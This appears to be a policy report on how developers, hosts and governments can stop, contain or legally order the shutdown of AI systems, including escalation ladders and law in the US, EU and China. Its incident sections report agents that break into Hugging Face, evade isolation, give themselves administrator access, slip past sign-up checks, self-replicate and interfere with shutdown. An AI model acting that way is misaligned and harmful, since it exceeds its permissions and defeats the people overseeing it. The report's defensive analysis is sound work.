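An agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into a customer's systems, may still work after the model stops, so they need to be cancelled separately. A thief who copied one could keep using it, and so could a program the agent left running. The developer may have to ask each customer to cancel the ones for its own systems. Customers can do this faster if each agent has separate credentials, because cancelling a shared key could also disconnect other software, such as the payroll system.

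The Fable 5 case also shows how fast a developer can stop serving a model. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, and the shutdown took at most seven hours, since *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Moon, 2026) reported the suspension by then. This was a fairly easy case because the models had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept running.

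Turning Fable 5 back on took much longer. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). By then, Anthropic had added a filter against one way of getting round the model's safeguards, and a government centre had reviewed them, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports. A developer that expects to switch a model off should decide in advance what evidence it would need to switch the model back on.

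Withdrawing a model from the public does not stop the developer from using it internally. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* therefore recommends suspending internal access too if a model is critically dangerous. Training may also have to stop, because models in training often use real tools. If engineers save a copy of the model every hour, an abrupt stop loses at most an hour of progress, though the developer still has to pay for the idle computers.

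A hosting company can cut the power or network connection if the developer has lost control of its own accounts. The two companies should agree beforehand on who may request this and how the host will confirm the caller's identity. Otherwise, an attacker could pose as the developer and shut down a service that hospitals need. Cutting the power would not stop stolen copies on other people's computers.

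Responders don't have to try these measures in order. If the danger is severe and they don't understand it, they can stop everything first and then restore the parts they can show are safe. In experiments, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so none of these measures should depend on the model's cooperation.

### How delay turns into harm

Suppose a company runs 500 agents that manage customers' accounts, and each takes six actions a minute. At 9:00 an update makes 1% of their actions harmful, or 30 of the 3,000 they take each minute. The monitoring system raises an alarm at 9:30. The engineer on duty investigates and gets permission to stop the agents at 9:40, and the stop command reaches the last of them at 9:45.

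The total number of harmful actions is *h* × (*D* + *P* + *S*), where *h* is the number of harmful actions per minute and *D*, *P* and *S* are the minutes spent on detection, permission and stopping. At 30 harmful actions per minute, with 30 minutes for detection, 10 for permission and 5 for stopping, the total is 1,350.

| Change to the response | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 1,350 |
| Halve the stopping delay | 1,275 |
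| Halve the permission delay | 1,200 |
| Slow the agents to a tenth of their speed at the alarm | 945 |
| Halve the detection delay | 900 |

Each minute saved prevents 30 harmful actions, whichever stage it comes from. Detection matters most here only because it takes the longest. If a company could detect trouble in one minute but needed three hours to find someone with permission to act, it would save more time by appointing a deputy than by buying a faster monitor.

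Slowing the agents automatically does nearly as much good as halving the detection delay, and it is easier to reverse than a full stop if the alarm is false. Carlucci and colleagues similarly propose that a system acting faster than its overseers can detect and stop harm should slow down or hold back its output until they catch up. They also count halting a model that is working normally as a hazard, which is another reason to start with a mild automatic response.

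Delaying a system's output can prevent some harm entirely. If the company had delayed every payment by an hour, none of the payments made since 9:00 would have gone out by 9:45, and staff could have cancelled the wrong ones. A delay would suit supplier invoices better than emergency purchases.

Delay does more damage when the rate of harm is growing. Suppose the company is still rolling out the update, so the rate of harmful actions starts at 30 a minute and doubles every 15 minutes. By 9:45 the total is about 4,500, with more than half occurring in the last 15 minutes. Stopping five minutes sooner would prevent about 1,100 harmful actions, compared with 150 if the rate stayed at 30 a minute. Staff should pause the rollout as soon as the alarm sounds, even if they aren't ready to stop the agents already using the update.

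The repair work also grows with the delay. If staff can reverse 900 of the original 1,350 actions, at five minutes each, the job will take 75 hours, and the other 450 actions will remain in effect.

### Who depends on the model

The main harm from stopping a model is disruption to the work that depends on it. *Deployment Corrections* warns that a shutdown could cause deaths or serious economic damage in some industries. It also predicts that developers will become less willing to withdraw models as customers rely on them more. Microsoft withdrew its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its error-prone science model Galactica after three days, before many customers could have built anything important on either. A hospital that had used a model for two years would find it much harder to give up.

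The person who has to decide may also suffer for being cautious. Carlucci and colleagues include a case in which someone knows the safe action but hesitates because of the consequences for themselves or the organisation. An engineer may face angry customers after stopping a major service over a false alarm, but may never be blamed for the extra harm caused by waiting another 20 minutes. Management can reduce this pressure by promising in advance to support any reasonable decision to stop.

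Infrastructure companies face a further problem because they often don't control the model. *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), points out that these companies must operate continuously, have little time for testing and may depend on models that a supplier controls. Suppose a developer switches a power company to an older model at 3 a.m. because of a fault that affects only legal advice. The older model may misread the company's maintenance codes, and the night staff may not know that anything has changed. The developer should tell such customers what it is switching and why, even when it can't wait for their agreement.

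Developers depend on their own models too. The generic AI company that Carlucci and colleagues describe uses frontier models to monitor its coding agents and review new code. If one model does all this work, switching it off also stops the monitoring of everything else. A faulty model could even block its own rollback, if engineers need approval from an automated reviewer that runs on that model and the reviewer rejects the change. An emergency procedure that lets two authorised people make the change without any model would avoid this.

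### Falling back on people

Customers need another way to work while the model is off. They might use a weaker model they trust, a second supplier with spare computing capacity, a simple program with fixed rules, or their own staff.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to check 1,200 prescriptions a day for dangerous doses and has to shut it down. If a pharmacist needs two minutes per prescription, checking them all by hand takes 40 hours a day, or five extra pharmacists on eight-hour shifts. Few hospitals have that many to spare. But if a fifth of the prescriptions involve high-risk drugs or very young patients, one extra pharmacist could check those. The hospital could use a simple dose calculator for the rest and accept a somewhat higher risk for a day or two.

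The hospital has to make these choices before the emergency. It needs to know which prescriptions are most dangerous, keep the dosing tables outside the AI system, and have a pharmacist it can call in. Staff also need to practice working out doses themselves, because they may have become slow at it after two years of approving a model's answers. If the hospital has done none of this, the developer may have to choose between leaving a faulty model running and leaving prescriptions unchecked.

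Thapa and colleagues recommend limiting this dependence from the start through "bounded deployment", in which the operator restricts what the AI system can reach and do, requires human approval for important steps, and keeps a way to roll back. A power company might let a model suggest repairs but not operate switches. If the model stopped, engineers would plan repairs more slowly, but the electricity would keep flowing.

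### A rule against blocking dependencies

Carlucci and colleagues propose that no technical or operational dependency should prevent a safe rollback or emergency shutdown. If a company finds such a dependency, it should restore its ability to stop the system before the system takes any more actions that affect safety. If the company has already suffered losses because it couldn't stop the system, it should use other means, such as cutting the network connection or revoking credentials, and then remove the dependency before using the system again.

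This rule comes from listing hazardous conditions at a generic AI company and stating the opposite of each, so it is a design requirement that has not been tested as a remedy. It was written for developers' internal systems but would be just as useful to customers.

Requiring companies to keep enough trained people to replace an AI system at any moment would be expensive. Companies often adopt AI to save labour, and keeping these people on standby could cancel much of the saving. The requirement might also do harm, because a hospital that can't afford standby pharmacists could decide not to use a model that catches more dosing errors than its staff do.

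A more practical version would let customers fall back to a reduced service for a limited time. The hospital could tell the developer that it can manage for 48 hours by checking only high-risk prescriptions. The developer would then know that it can stop the model at once and has two days to provide a safe replacement. Customers that can't manage for even an hour should be the first to get a second system, since a fault in the model could endanger them whether or not the developer switches it off.

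## What does it take to contain an AI system acting outside its developer's control?

How to contain an AI system depends mainly on who controls the computers it runs on. A developer can stop a model running on its own computers, though other companies may still have to close accounts the model opened and cancel keys it took. If a thief or a stranger is running a copy, the developer cannot switch it off, so defenders must seek help from whoever owns the computers or protect the likely targets. Governments could try more drastic measures, such as shutting down the internet, but these would do enormous harm and might well fail.

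| Situation | Who controls the computers | What still works | What no longer works |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent on the developer's servers uses outside accounts | The developer | Stopping the model, closing the accounts, cancelling the keys | Shutdown alone, if the agent left programs or passwords elsewhere |
| Someone runs stolen weights | The thief, or a cloud company the thief rents from | Suspending the thief's cloud account, seizing the computers, protecting targets | The developer's filters, monitoring and shutdown controls |
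| People run openly released weights | Anyone who has downloaded them | Patching targets, warning defenders, limiting large-scale computing | Recalling the weights |
| A system runs itself on computers nobody has identified | Owners who may not know it is there | Patching, cancelling keys, isolating networks, searching for copies | Any measure that requires knowing where the computer is |

One emergency can move between these situations. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could break into vulnerable machines and set up a working model there. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of attempts, but it installed Qwen, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. A hosted agent could therefore leave another model running after its developer stops the agent, without stealing its own weights.

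### Closing accounts and cancelling keys

OpenAI's models were running on the company's own servers when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, staff discovered the models' activity through a security alert on 19 July and began stopping the test runs soon afterwards. Early on 20 July, staff removed 22 administrator accounts the models had created and disabled 311 software repositories the models had used to pass messages.

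The agents had also kept login details and other files in an account on another company's storage service. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face had found the same storage account in its own investigation. Until then, neither company knew they were investigating the same intrusion.

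Hugging Face took several containment steps without knowing whose model was responsible. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. These steps shut the agents out of Hugging Face but couldn't stop them from attacking other targets. OpenAI could stop the agents, but it couldn't cancel another company's credentials.

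Responders have to replace the keys that create credentials as well as the credentials themselves, because an intruder with such a key can issue new ones. On 19 July a different OpenAI model found a signing key that earlier agents had left in storage and used it to give itself administrator access.

An agent may also open accounts that its developer doesn't know about. During Anthropic's tests, Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish malicious software. Anthropic reports that the model tried and failed to get a phone number, then found a free email provider that let it sign up without one. Sign-up checks slowed it down, but it needed only one provider with weaker checks. The software registry removed the malicious package after roughly 90 minutes, not the hour that Anthropic first reported, according to noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents*.

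Defenders may need to run their own AI model to keep up with an attacker. Hugging Face first tried to analyse records of the attack with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. The company instead ran GLM-5.2, an openly available Chinese model, on its own computers, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days. A company that hasn't chosen and tested such a model beforehand may lose that time during an attack.

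### Limits set in advance

Some measures need no coordination during an emergency because they are already in place. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) recommends limiting where a company uses an AI system and which tools and permissions the system has, an approach close to Thapa and colleagues' bounded deployment. Apollo argues that tests of a model's abilities and tendencies are not yet mature enough to govern by, whereas a company can list the tools and permissions it has granted. Such limits are therefore especially useful against failures that no test anticipated.

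Networks are not isolated from one another if they share a service. OpenAI's test machines were supposed to be isolated, but many used the same internal service for downloading software, with the same login details. The agents used it to pass messages to one another and to reach the internet. After the incident, OpenAI removed the service from that research environment and required every job there to run inside a small virtual machine.

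Apollo expects commercial pressure to widen AI systems' permissions over time, so companies would have to keep checking those permissions. A company's limits on permissions also apply only to the systems it runs itself. Someone running stolen weights chooses the model's tools and permissions. But a bank that lets no single login transfer more than $10,000 still has some protection, whichever model is attacking it.

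### Stolen weights on rented computers

A thief who has a frontier model's weights still needs expensive hardware to run it, and may have to rent that hardware. A cloud company can suspend the thief's account within minutes of identifying it. Whether a government can compel the company to do so depends on the law. Finding the account is harder, because cloud companies don't normally inspect what customers run. The developer could give them a digital fingerprint of the stolen file, but the thief can change the fingerprint by altering one of the model's billions of numbers. Investigators may do better by looking for a new customer who suddenly rents about as much hardware as the model needs.

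Chip makers can do less than cloud companies, since they generally can't switch off chips they have already sold. Gruetzemacher proposes that autonomous robots should stop working unless computers under human control regularly authorise them, with the check built into the hardware. AI chips could work the same way. But anyone who broke into the authorisation system could switch off legitimate data centres, including ones hospitals rely on.

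A developer has its best chance to contain a model before the weights are stolen, and Somani and colleagues want governments to help make model weights more secure. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI moved the weights of the models involved into restricted storage. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using that family of models was shut down, but on 29 July they found one more version receiving a little traffic. A developer that can lose track of a copy on its own servers will struggle to prove that no copy has left them.

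### Why nobody can recall released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can save a copy and run it without an internet connection. The developer can delete the original files, ask other sites to remove theirs and change the licence, but none of this affects copies people have already saved. People also make altered versions, some with the safeguards removed, and share them under other names. Taking down the main download page may still be worthwhile in the first few hours, before many people have copied the files.

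A developer can ban people who misuse a model it hosts, but not people who misuse a model on their own computers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes malicious operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, across seven areas of harm.

Once a model's weights have been released, the most useful response is usually to protect the systems it could be used to attack. Suppose a newly released model turns out to be good at breaking into one brand of hospital database. The developer can run the model against that database, find the flaws an attacker would find, and report them privately to the database's maker. The maker writes a patch, and hospitals that can't install it immediately disconnect the database from the internet until they can. Doing this before the release would be better, because attackers wouldn't have the model yet.

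Software patches don't stop a biological weapon, so the equivalent defense is to monitor the materials and equipment an attacker would need. Gruetzemacher suggests monitoring production equipment for bioengineering.

Cloud companies could also limit a mass attack by stopping unknown customers from running thousands of copies at once. This will help less as small models improve. In Air and colleagues' tests, a fairly small version of Qwen copied itself in a third of attempts, using one A100, a data-centre chip first sold in 2020. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) warns that open models will soon match the abilities its own models showed in the intrusion.

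Keeping every capable model private would have its own drawback in an emergency, since Hugging Face relied on an open one. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* argues for strengthening society's defences instead. Defences that could stop even a superintelligent system from doing harm would also protect people from openly released models, which aligning one company's model would not. It is far from certain that defences could be made that strong, and the paper's title itself describes the task as difficult.

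### Copies on unidentified computers

A system that copies itself can end up on machines whose owners don't know it is there. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a self-spreading program built on smaller open-weight models. In a seven-day test on one network, it copied itself from machine to machine without being designed to exploit any particular weakness.

Responders can stop the spread without finding every copy, as long as each copy leaves fewer than one new copy on average. If each copy attacks *n* machines before somebody removes it, and each attack succeeds with probability *s*, that average is *n* × *s*. With five attacks and the one-in-three success rate of the small Qwen model, it is about 1.65. At that rate, a single copy leads to about 150 new ones in the tenth round alone. If patches cut the success rate to 15%, the average falls to 0.75 and the spread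 dies out. Without patches, removing copies after three attacks instead of five would lower the average to 0.99, which is barely enough.

Real machines may be harder to break into than the ones Air and colleagues used, but a real AI system could also attack far more than five. Defenders would therefore want to make each machine harder to break into and limit how many the system can attack.

Isolating networks reduces the number of machines each copy of the AI system can reach. A hospital that disconnects from the internet protects its internal records from copies running elsewhere, even if nobody knows where those copies are. It can keep treating patients if it has already separated its ward systems from those that need an outside connection. If everything depends on one online service, disconnecting may do as much harm as the AI system would.

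### Gruetzemacher's ladder of measures

Gruetzemacher's 2026 framework, which covers only catastrophic incidents, sorts containment measures into three classes by how disruptive they are. Each class has separate measures for adversarial and accidental loss of control.

| Class | If the system is resisting | If the loss of control is accidental |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI systems against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated test environments, human approval at set points |
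| 1 | Dividing or shutting down networks, denying it computing power, coordinating with other countries | Emergency shutdown orders from regulators, dividing national networks, emergency limits on computing |
| 2 | Shutting down power and industrial production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, disconnecting infrastructure across borders |

Class 0 measures affect at most one data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, and Class 2 measures shut much of it down. Gruetzemacher expects Class 2 measures to harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. He reserves Class 2 for when humanity is about to lose control of its future.

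Containment measures take away what an AI system needs to keep operating, such as data centres, networks and electricity. If the system resists, officials would escalate one step at a time, with more senior approval for each step. A system that survives containment can start again if officials lift the restrictions too soon.

Something similar happened on a small scale at OpenAI before the Hugging Face intrusion. On 5 July staff took the compromised software service offline and then rebuilt it, which also erased the agents' messages. Tests resumed on 7 July. By the next day agents had found another way onto the internet and another way to leave messages. The staff in charge had closed the holes they knew about but hadn't realised that the agents were cooperating.

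Gruetzemacher suggests a damage threshold for each class, set at roughly the harm that its measures would cause. This would keep the response in proportion, but the response could be too slow if officials counted only damage already done. The framework describes a short window when a capable system has escaped but still depends on a few computers that responders can identify. At that point the system may have done almost no damage. Officials would do better to compare the harm from acting with the harm they expect from waiting.

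They would need other guidance to make that comparison. The framework doesn't cover how to detect and verify an incident, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the boundaries between its classes are unclear and that it covers international coordination too briefly.

### Three options with global reach

Vermeer's 2025 RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, looks at what the United States might do alone and at short notice against an AI system that had spread worldwide and threatened humanity.

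One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, which would send electromagnetic pulses to the ground and damage electronics. The strongest part of each pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering the contiguous United States would take roughly 50 to 100 explosions, and covering a tenth of the world's land about 150. Data centres might survive even then, since a windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse to about a tenth of its strength. The power grid is more vulnerable, but people would need it too. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for the start of a war and retaliate.

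A worldwide internet shutdown is difficult because the internet has no single off switch. The US government could try to make the largest network companies stop announcing the routes that carry traffic to them, but most of these companies are probably based abroad. Disabling the root servers of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses, looks more feasible because nine of the twelve organisations that run them have headquarters on US territory. But many networks keep local copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI system could also use the numerical addresses directly, since software depends on website names much less than people do.

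Workers could instead disconnect the internet's physical links. There are more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks pass traffic to one another, and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but private links and satellites would still work. Any effective shutdown would also disrupt banking, emergency services and industrial control systems. The AI system would remain on every computer it had already reached, and people would have to organise the clean-up without the internet.

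Vermeer also considers AI tools built to fight the rogue system. One type, called "digital vermin", would spread widely and use up the computing power the rogue system needed. Another would hunt for copies of the rogue system and delete them. The hunter might have the advantage of running on whole data centres while its target had to find computers wherever it could. But a hunter with enough freedom to win might also escape human control, and strict limits might cause it to lose. The vermin could go on clogging computers after the emergency unless they had an off switch, which the rogue system might find and use.

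Vermeer thinks these tools are highly speculative but more likely to work than the other options. Gruetzemacher would use them to remove a system that other measures had already contained, because the tools can't quickly cut off its power or network access. Gruetzemacher peer-reviewed Vermeer's paper, so the two assessments are not fully independent.

Vermeer's pessimism applies to global actions that one country could take alone. The paper deliberately leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, and concludes that countries could do more if they planned regional and national responses together beforehand.

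### Would stockpiles make drastic action more usable?

Gruetzemacher argues that leaders would be more willing to order a drastic shutdown if they knew their country had enough food, medicine and backup power to get through it. A simple calculation supports this. Let *L* be the number of deaths the AI system would cause if nobody acted, *e* the chance that a shutdown would prevent them, and *C* the number of deaths the shutdown itself would cause. A shutdown saves lives on average only if the probability that the threat is real exceeds *C* ÷ (*e* × *L*).

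Suppose the system would kill a million people, and a shutdown would kill 20,000.

| Chance that the shutdown works | Certainty needed without stockpiles | Certainty needed if stockpiles cut shutdown deaths to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2.5% |
| 2% | 100% | 25% |

Food stockpiles make it reasonable to attempt a shutdown on weaker evidence, as Gruetzemacher claims. But the chance that the shutdown works matters just as much, and Vermeer's paper suggests that chance may be low for worldwide measures. Plans to cut off particular data centres or divide a national network could help more than extra food if they made a shutdown much more likely to work.

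Stockpiles could also run out before officials can safely lift the restrictions. If verifying that the system is gone takes three weeks, a hospital with four days of generator fuel will lose power long before then. The country would need a way to restore hospitals and water pumps first, on computers that responders had checked.

Cutting grid power might leave homes dark while the AI system kept running, because many data centres have their own generators. Gruetzemacher proposes fitting large power plants and distribution systems with physical shutdown controls that a cyberattack can't bypass. Data centres' generators would need these controls too.

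Leaders may hesitate even when they have the supplies they need. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise on a robot insurgency, participants playing senior US security officials had to respond to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. In the scenario, AI controlled robots, drones and infrastructure such as water and power supplies. One of the participants' main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack, so that they could decide how to deal with other countries. Leaders may also hesitate to shut down a shared network because another government might treat the shutdown as an attack.

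Gruetzemacher also suggests that a well-prepared country could deter an AI system from trying to take control. Deterrence would work only on a system that weighed its chances of success and cared about failing. A national food reserve probably would not have deterred Mythos 5, which recklessly pursued an assigned task.

Making shutdowns less harmful could also make leaders too quick to order them, whether over a false alarm or to silence political opponents. That risk is a reason to restrict who may order a shutdown, not a reason to forgo preparations such as fuel reserves for hospitals. Food, medicine and backup power would also be useful in an earthquake or an ordinary cyberattack, so a government can justify buying them even if it never expects to fight a rogue AI system. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues more broadly that resilience should be a core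 part of national AI strategy.

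## Who can order emergency measures, and what do current laws require?

Neither California's frontier AI law nor New York's lets an official order a developer to switch off a dangerous model. The European Commission can require a developer to withdraw one from the EU market, but it has no fast procedure for doing so. Federal officials in the United States would have to stretch powers that Congress created for wars, trade and crime. The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, summarizes the problem as "reporting is not response". That is a fair criticism of American law, but the reporting duties are weaker than it suggests. None of the AI break-ins that companies disclosed in the summer of 2026 triggered California's reporting duty.

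### What developers have to report

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the state's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in March 2026, but it does not take effect until 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three states define a "critical safety incident" identically. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law, lists four kinds:

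- Someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person is hurt or dies as a result.
- A developer loses control of a model, with the same result.
- A "catastrophic risk" comes true. This means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.
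- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke such deception don't count.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines. Developers that don't sign the Code must show another way that they comply with the Act.

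| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | No, starts on 1 January 2027 | Yes. Developers' duties began in August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers in August 2026 |
| What counts as an incident? | The four kinds above | The same four kinds | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
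| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident has occurred, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | "Without undue delay". The Code allows 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
| Whom must the developer tell? | The state's Office of Emergency Services. In 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services. In 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
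| Does it cover an unlisted kind of failure? | Rarely | Rarely | Usually, if the failure causes serious harm |
| Can anyone order a withdrawal or shutdown? | No | No | The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |

Suppose a patient dies because the purchasing agents in the saline example have left a hospital without supplies. The EU definition covers this death, because it depends on the harm and includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. The American definition probably doesn't, because the agents made no weapon, committed no crime and did what their users wanted, so nobody had lost control of them. The EU rules are weaker on near misses, since most events have to cause serious harm before they count.

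### The first test of California's law

SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Three of the four kinds of incident that companies must report under the law require injury or catastrophic damage, and the break-in caused neither. The fourth requires deception, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the break-in met every part of that test. They also object that the test may force a company to investigate an incident thoroughly just to find out whether it has to file a report, when reports are meant to give officials information they don't have.

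An official from California's Office of Emergency Services testified at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that similar break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models didn't trigger California's AI law. A broader definition, such as one covering any event that weakens a developer's safety claims, would have included these cases.

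Even if SB 53 had covered the compromised software service that OpenAI took offline on 5 July, its deadline would have let the company wait until 20 July to report it, four days after Hugging Face announced the attack. New York's 72-hour limit would have required a report by 8 July, when the agents were already back on the internet. A report that day might have led someone to ask why the tests had restarted, but no state official could have ordered OpenAI to stop them.

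In both states, a developer has to report only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have investigative powers to find out how the developer detected the problem and whether any harm is continuing. When a full report would interfere with the response, Arnold and Llerena would accept a simple notice first and the details later. New York's office can make rules that require more information after an incident, so it could achieve part of what they propose without a new law.

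Members of the public can also file reports in both states. This could matter when a hospital notices a failure before the developer does, but officials don't have to read those reports.

A large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million in California. New York's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both laws define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of that revenue.

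### Europe's power to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to restrict access to a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can make the request where it is "necessary and appropriate", so the failure does not have to match a previously listed scenario.

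This is a real response power, so The Future Society's criticism fits the EU less well. But the article was not written for emergencies. It contains no timetable for urgent cases and lets the Commission start with a "structured dialogue" with the developer. That could work for a model that gives dangerous medical advice over several weeks, but it would be far too slow for agents that take thousands of actions an hour. Withdrawal also applies to models on the European market, and the break-ins in the summer of 2026 happened during tests, so cutting off European customers would not have stopped them.

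### American powers that officials might stretch

Wasil and colleagues observed in 2024 that the federal government's National Preparedness Report did not include AI risk. They proposed an emergency unit that would forecast dangerous capabilities, coordinate departments and alert national security advisers. The Future Society finds that there is still no federal plan for a system that crosses a dangerous capability threshold. Officials would probably have to use some combination of these older powers:

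| Existing power | What it might do in an AI emergency | Why it may not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Cut off foreign users, including foreign nationals inside the United States | They govern who has access, so American users and the developer could carry on |
| Defense Production Act | Make companies hand over information, or put government orders for computing first | Congress wrote it to secure supplies, and a company could challenge its use to stop a service |
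| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Block dealings with a foreign thief, or with a foreign company hosting a stolen copy | The threat must come largely from abroad |
| Section 706 of the Communications Act | Close communications facilities | For wired networks it requires a war or the threat of one, and nobody has tested it on the modern internet |
| Court warrants | Let the FBI seize servers or remove malicious programs from private computers, as it did in 2021 | Agents need evidence of a crime, a judge's approval and a way to reach the machines |
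| Emergency directives from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency | Make civilian federal agencies disconnect a model | They do not bind private companies |

Export controls are the only legal measure that has shut down a frontier model so far. In June 2026, Anthropic responded to an export control order by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, only because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. With better identity checks, the same order would leave American users connected, so officials should not rely on it as an emergency stop.

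These powers are strongest against a foreign thief and weakest against an accident at an American company. If a faulty update made an American developer's agents cancel hospital orders across the country, there would be no foreign enemy, no war and probably no crime. Federal officials could disconnect government hospitals and ask the company to stop the agents, but if it refused, they might have no legal way to stop them.

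On 4 October 2026, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, the Washington Examiner reported. Its role in an emergency remains unclear. The choice of leader suggests an emphasis on intelligence and coordination, which would help if model weights were stolen. A president can tell agencies to work together but cannot create new legal powers over private companies by setting up a task force. Clayton's group could still prepare for an emergency by deciding which agency would use each existing power and drafting the orders.

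### China's four phases

China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four stages. Authorities first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then rescue people and limit the damage, and finally rebuild. Officials have used this sequence for natural disasters, serious accidents and epidemics. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, published guidelines that apply it to generative AI services. The guidelines sort security incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

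Chinese regulators got early practice in 2026, when an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread quickly through technology companies and local governments. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* describes the national computer emergency team's warning that OpenClaw might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data. Central regulators restricted its use in state-owned companies and government agencies. An industry alliance advised organisations to watch for abnormal behaviour and shut the agent down as soon as they found a risk. The danger was fairly minor, but the response reached many users of software that nobody could withdraw.

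The Chinese government has a clearer legal basis for drastic action than the US government does. Its Cybersecurity Law allows officials, with the State Council's approval, to restrict network communications in a particular area during a major security incident.

China lacks detailed rules on when to act on frontier AI. TC260's guidelines are not binding. The country's main security standard for generative AI covers 31 risks, mostly related to content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. An early draft directed developers to pay attention to models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological weapons, but developers still have no general duty to test for catastrophic dangers before release. The published rules also don't specify which capabilities should trigger which measures, or what evidence would justify stopping a frontier model.

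*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* proposes that regulators require every frontier developer to have a safety framework with capability thresholds. This requirement would cover much of the first two phases. The paper acknowledges that such frameworks work less well against unforeseeable threats and that response and recovery need other measures.

### Who should be able to stop a model?

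In the United States, the developer currently almost always decides whether to take emergency measures. It knows its systems best and can act within minutes. Some developers use this freedom responsibly. OpenAI, for example, paused some internal work on its Astra model in August 2026 until it had stronger security controls (Fortune, 2026). But a developer also loses money every hour its model is off, and its managers may be the people who made the mistake. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the think tank Encode AI, told Mission Local that OpenAI seemed to have "continued business as usual" after early red flags. Outside investigators had agreed not to examine how well the company responded, so their report could not establish whether he was right.

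A regulator with powers granted in advance could overrule a reluctant company. In November 2026 California's government recommended that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and that developers be required to have independently verified plans for shutting down their models (Governor's office, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). These recommendations are not yet law. California bills usually take effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to make them urgent (Moses, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, 2026), so a bill passed in 2027 would normally take effect in 2028.

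Requiring developers to be able to shut down their models is different from giving someone the power to order a shutdown. An order is useless if the developer can't carry it out, and a developer that can shut down its model may not do so if nobody can order it to. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to keep the ability to shut their models down promptly. A proposed California ballot initiative would go further by creating a commission that could issue emergency orders against imminent catastrophic harm and delay some increases in AI capability, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office.

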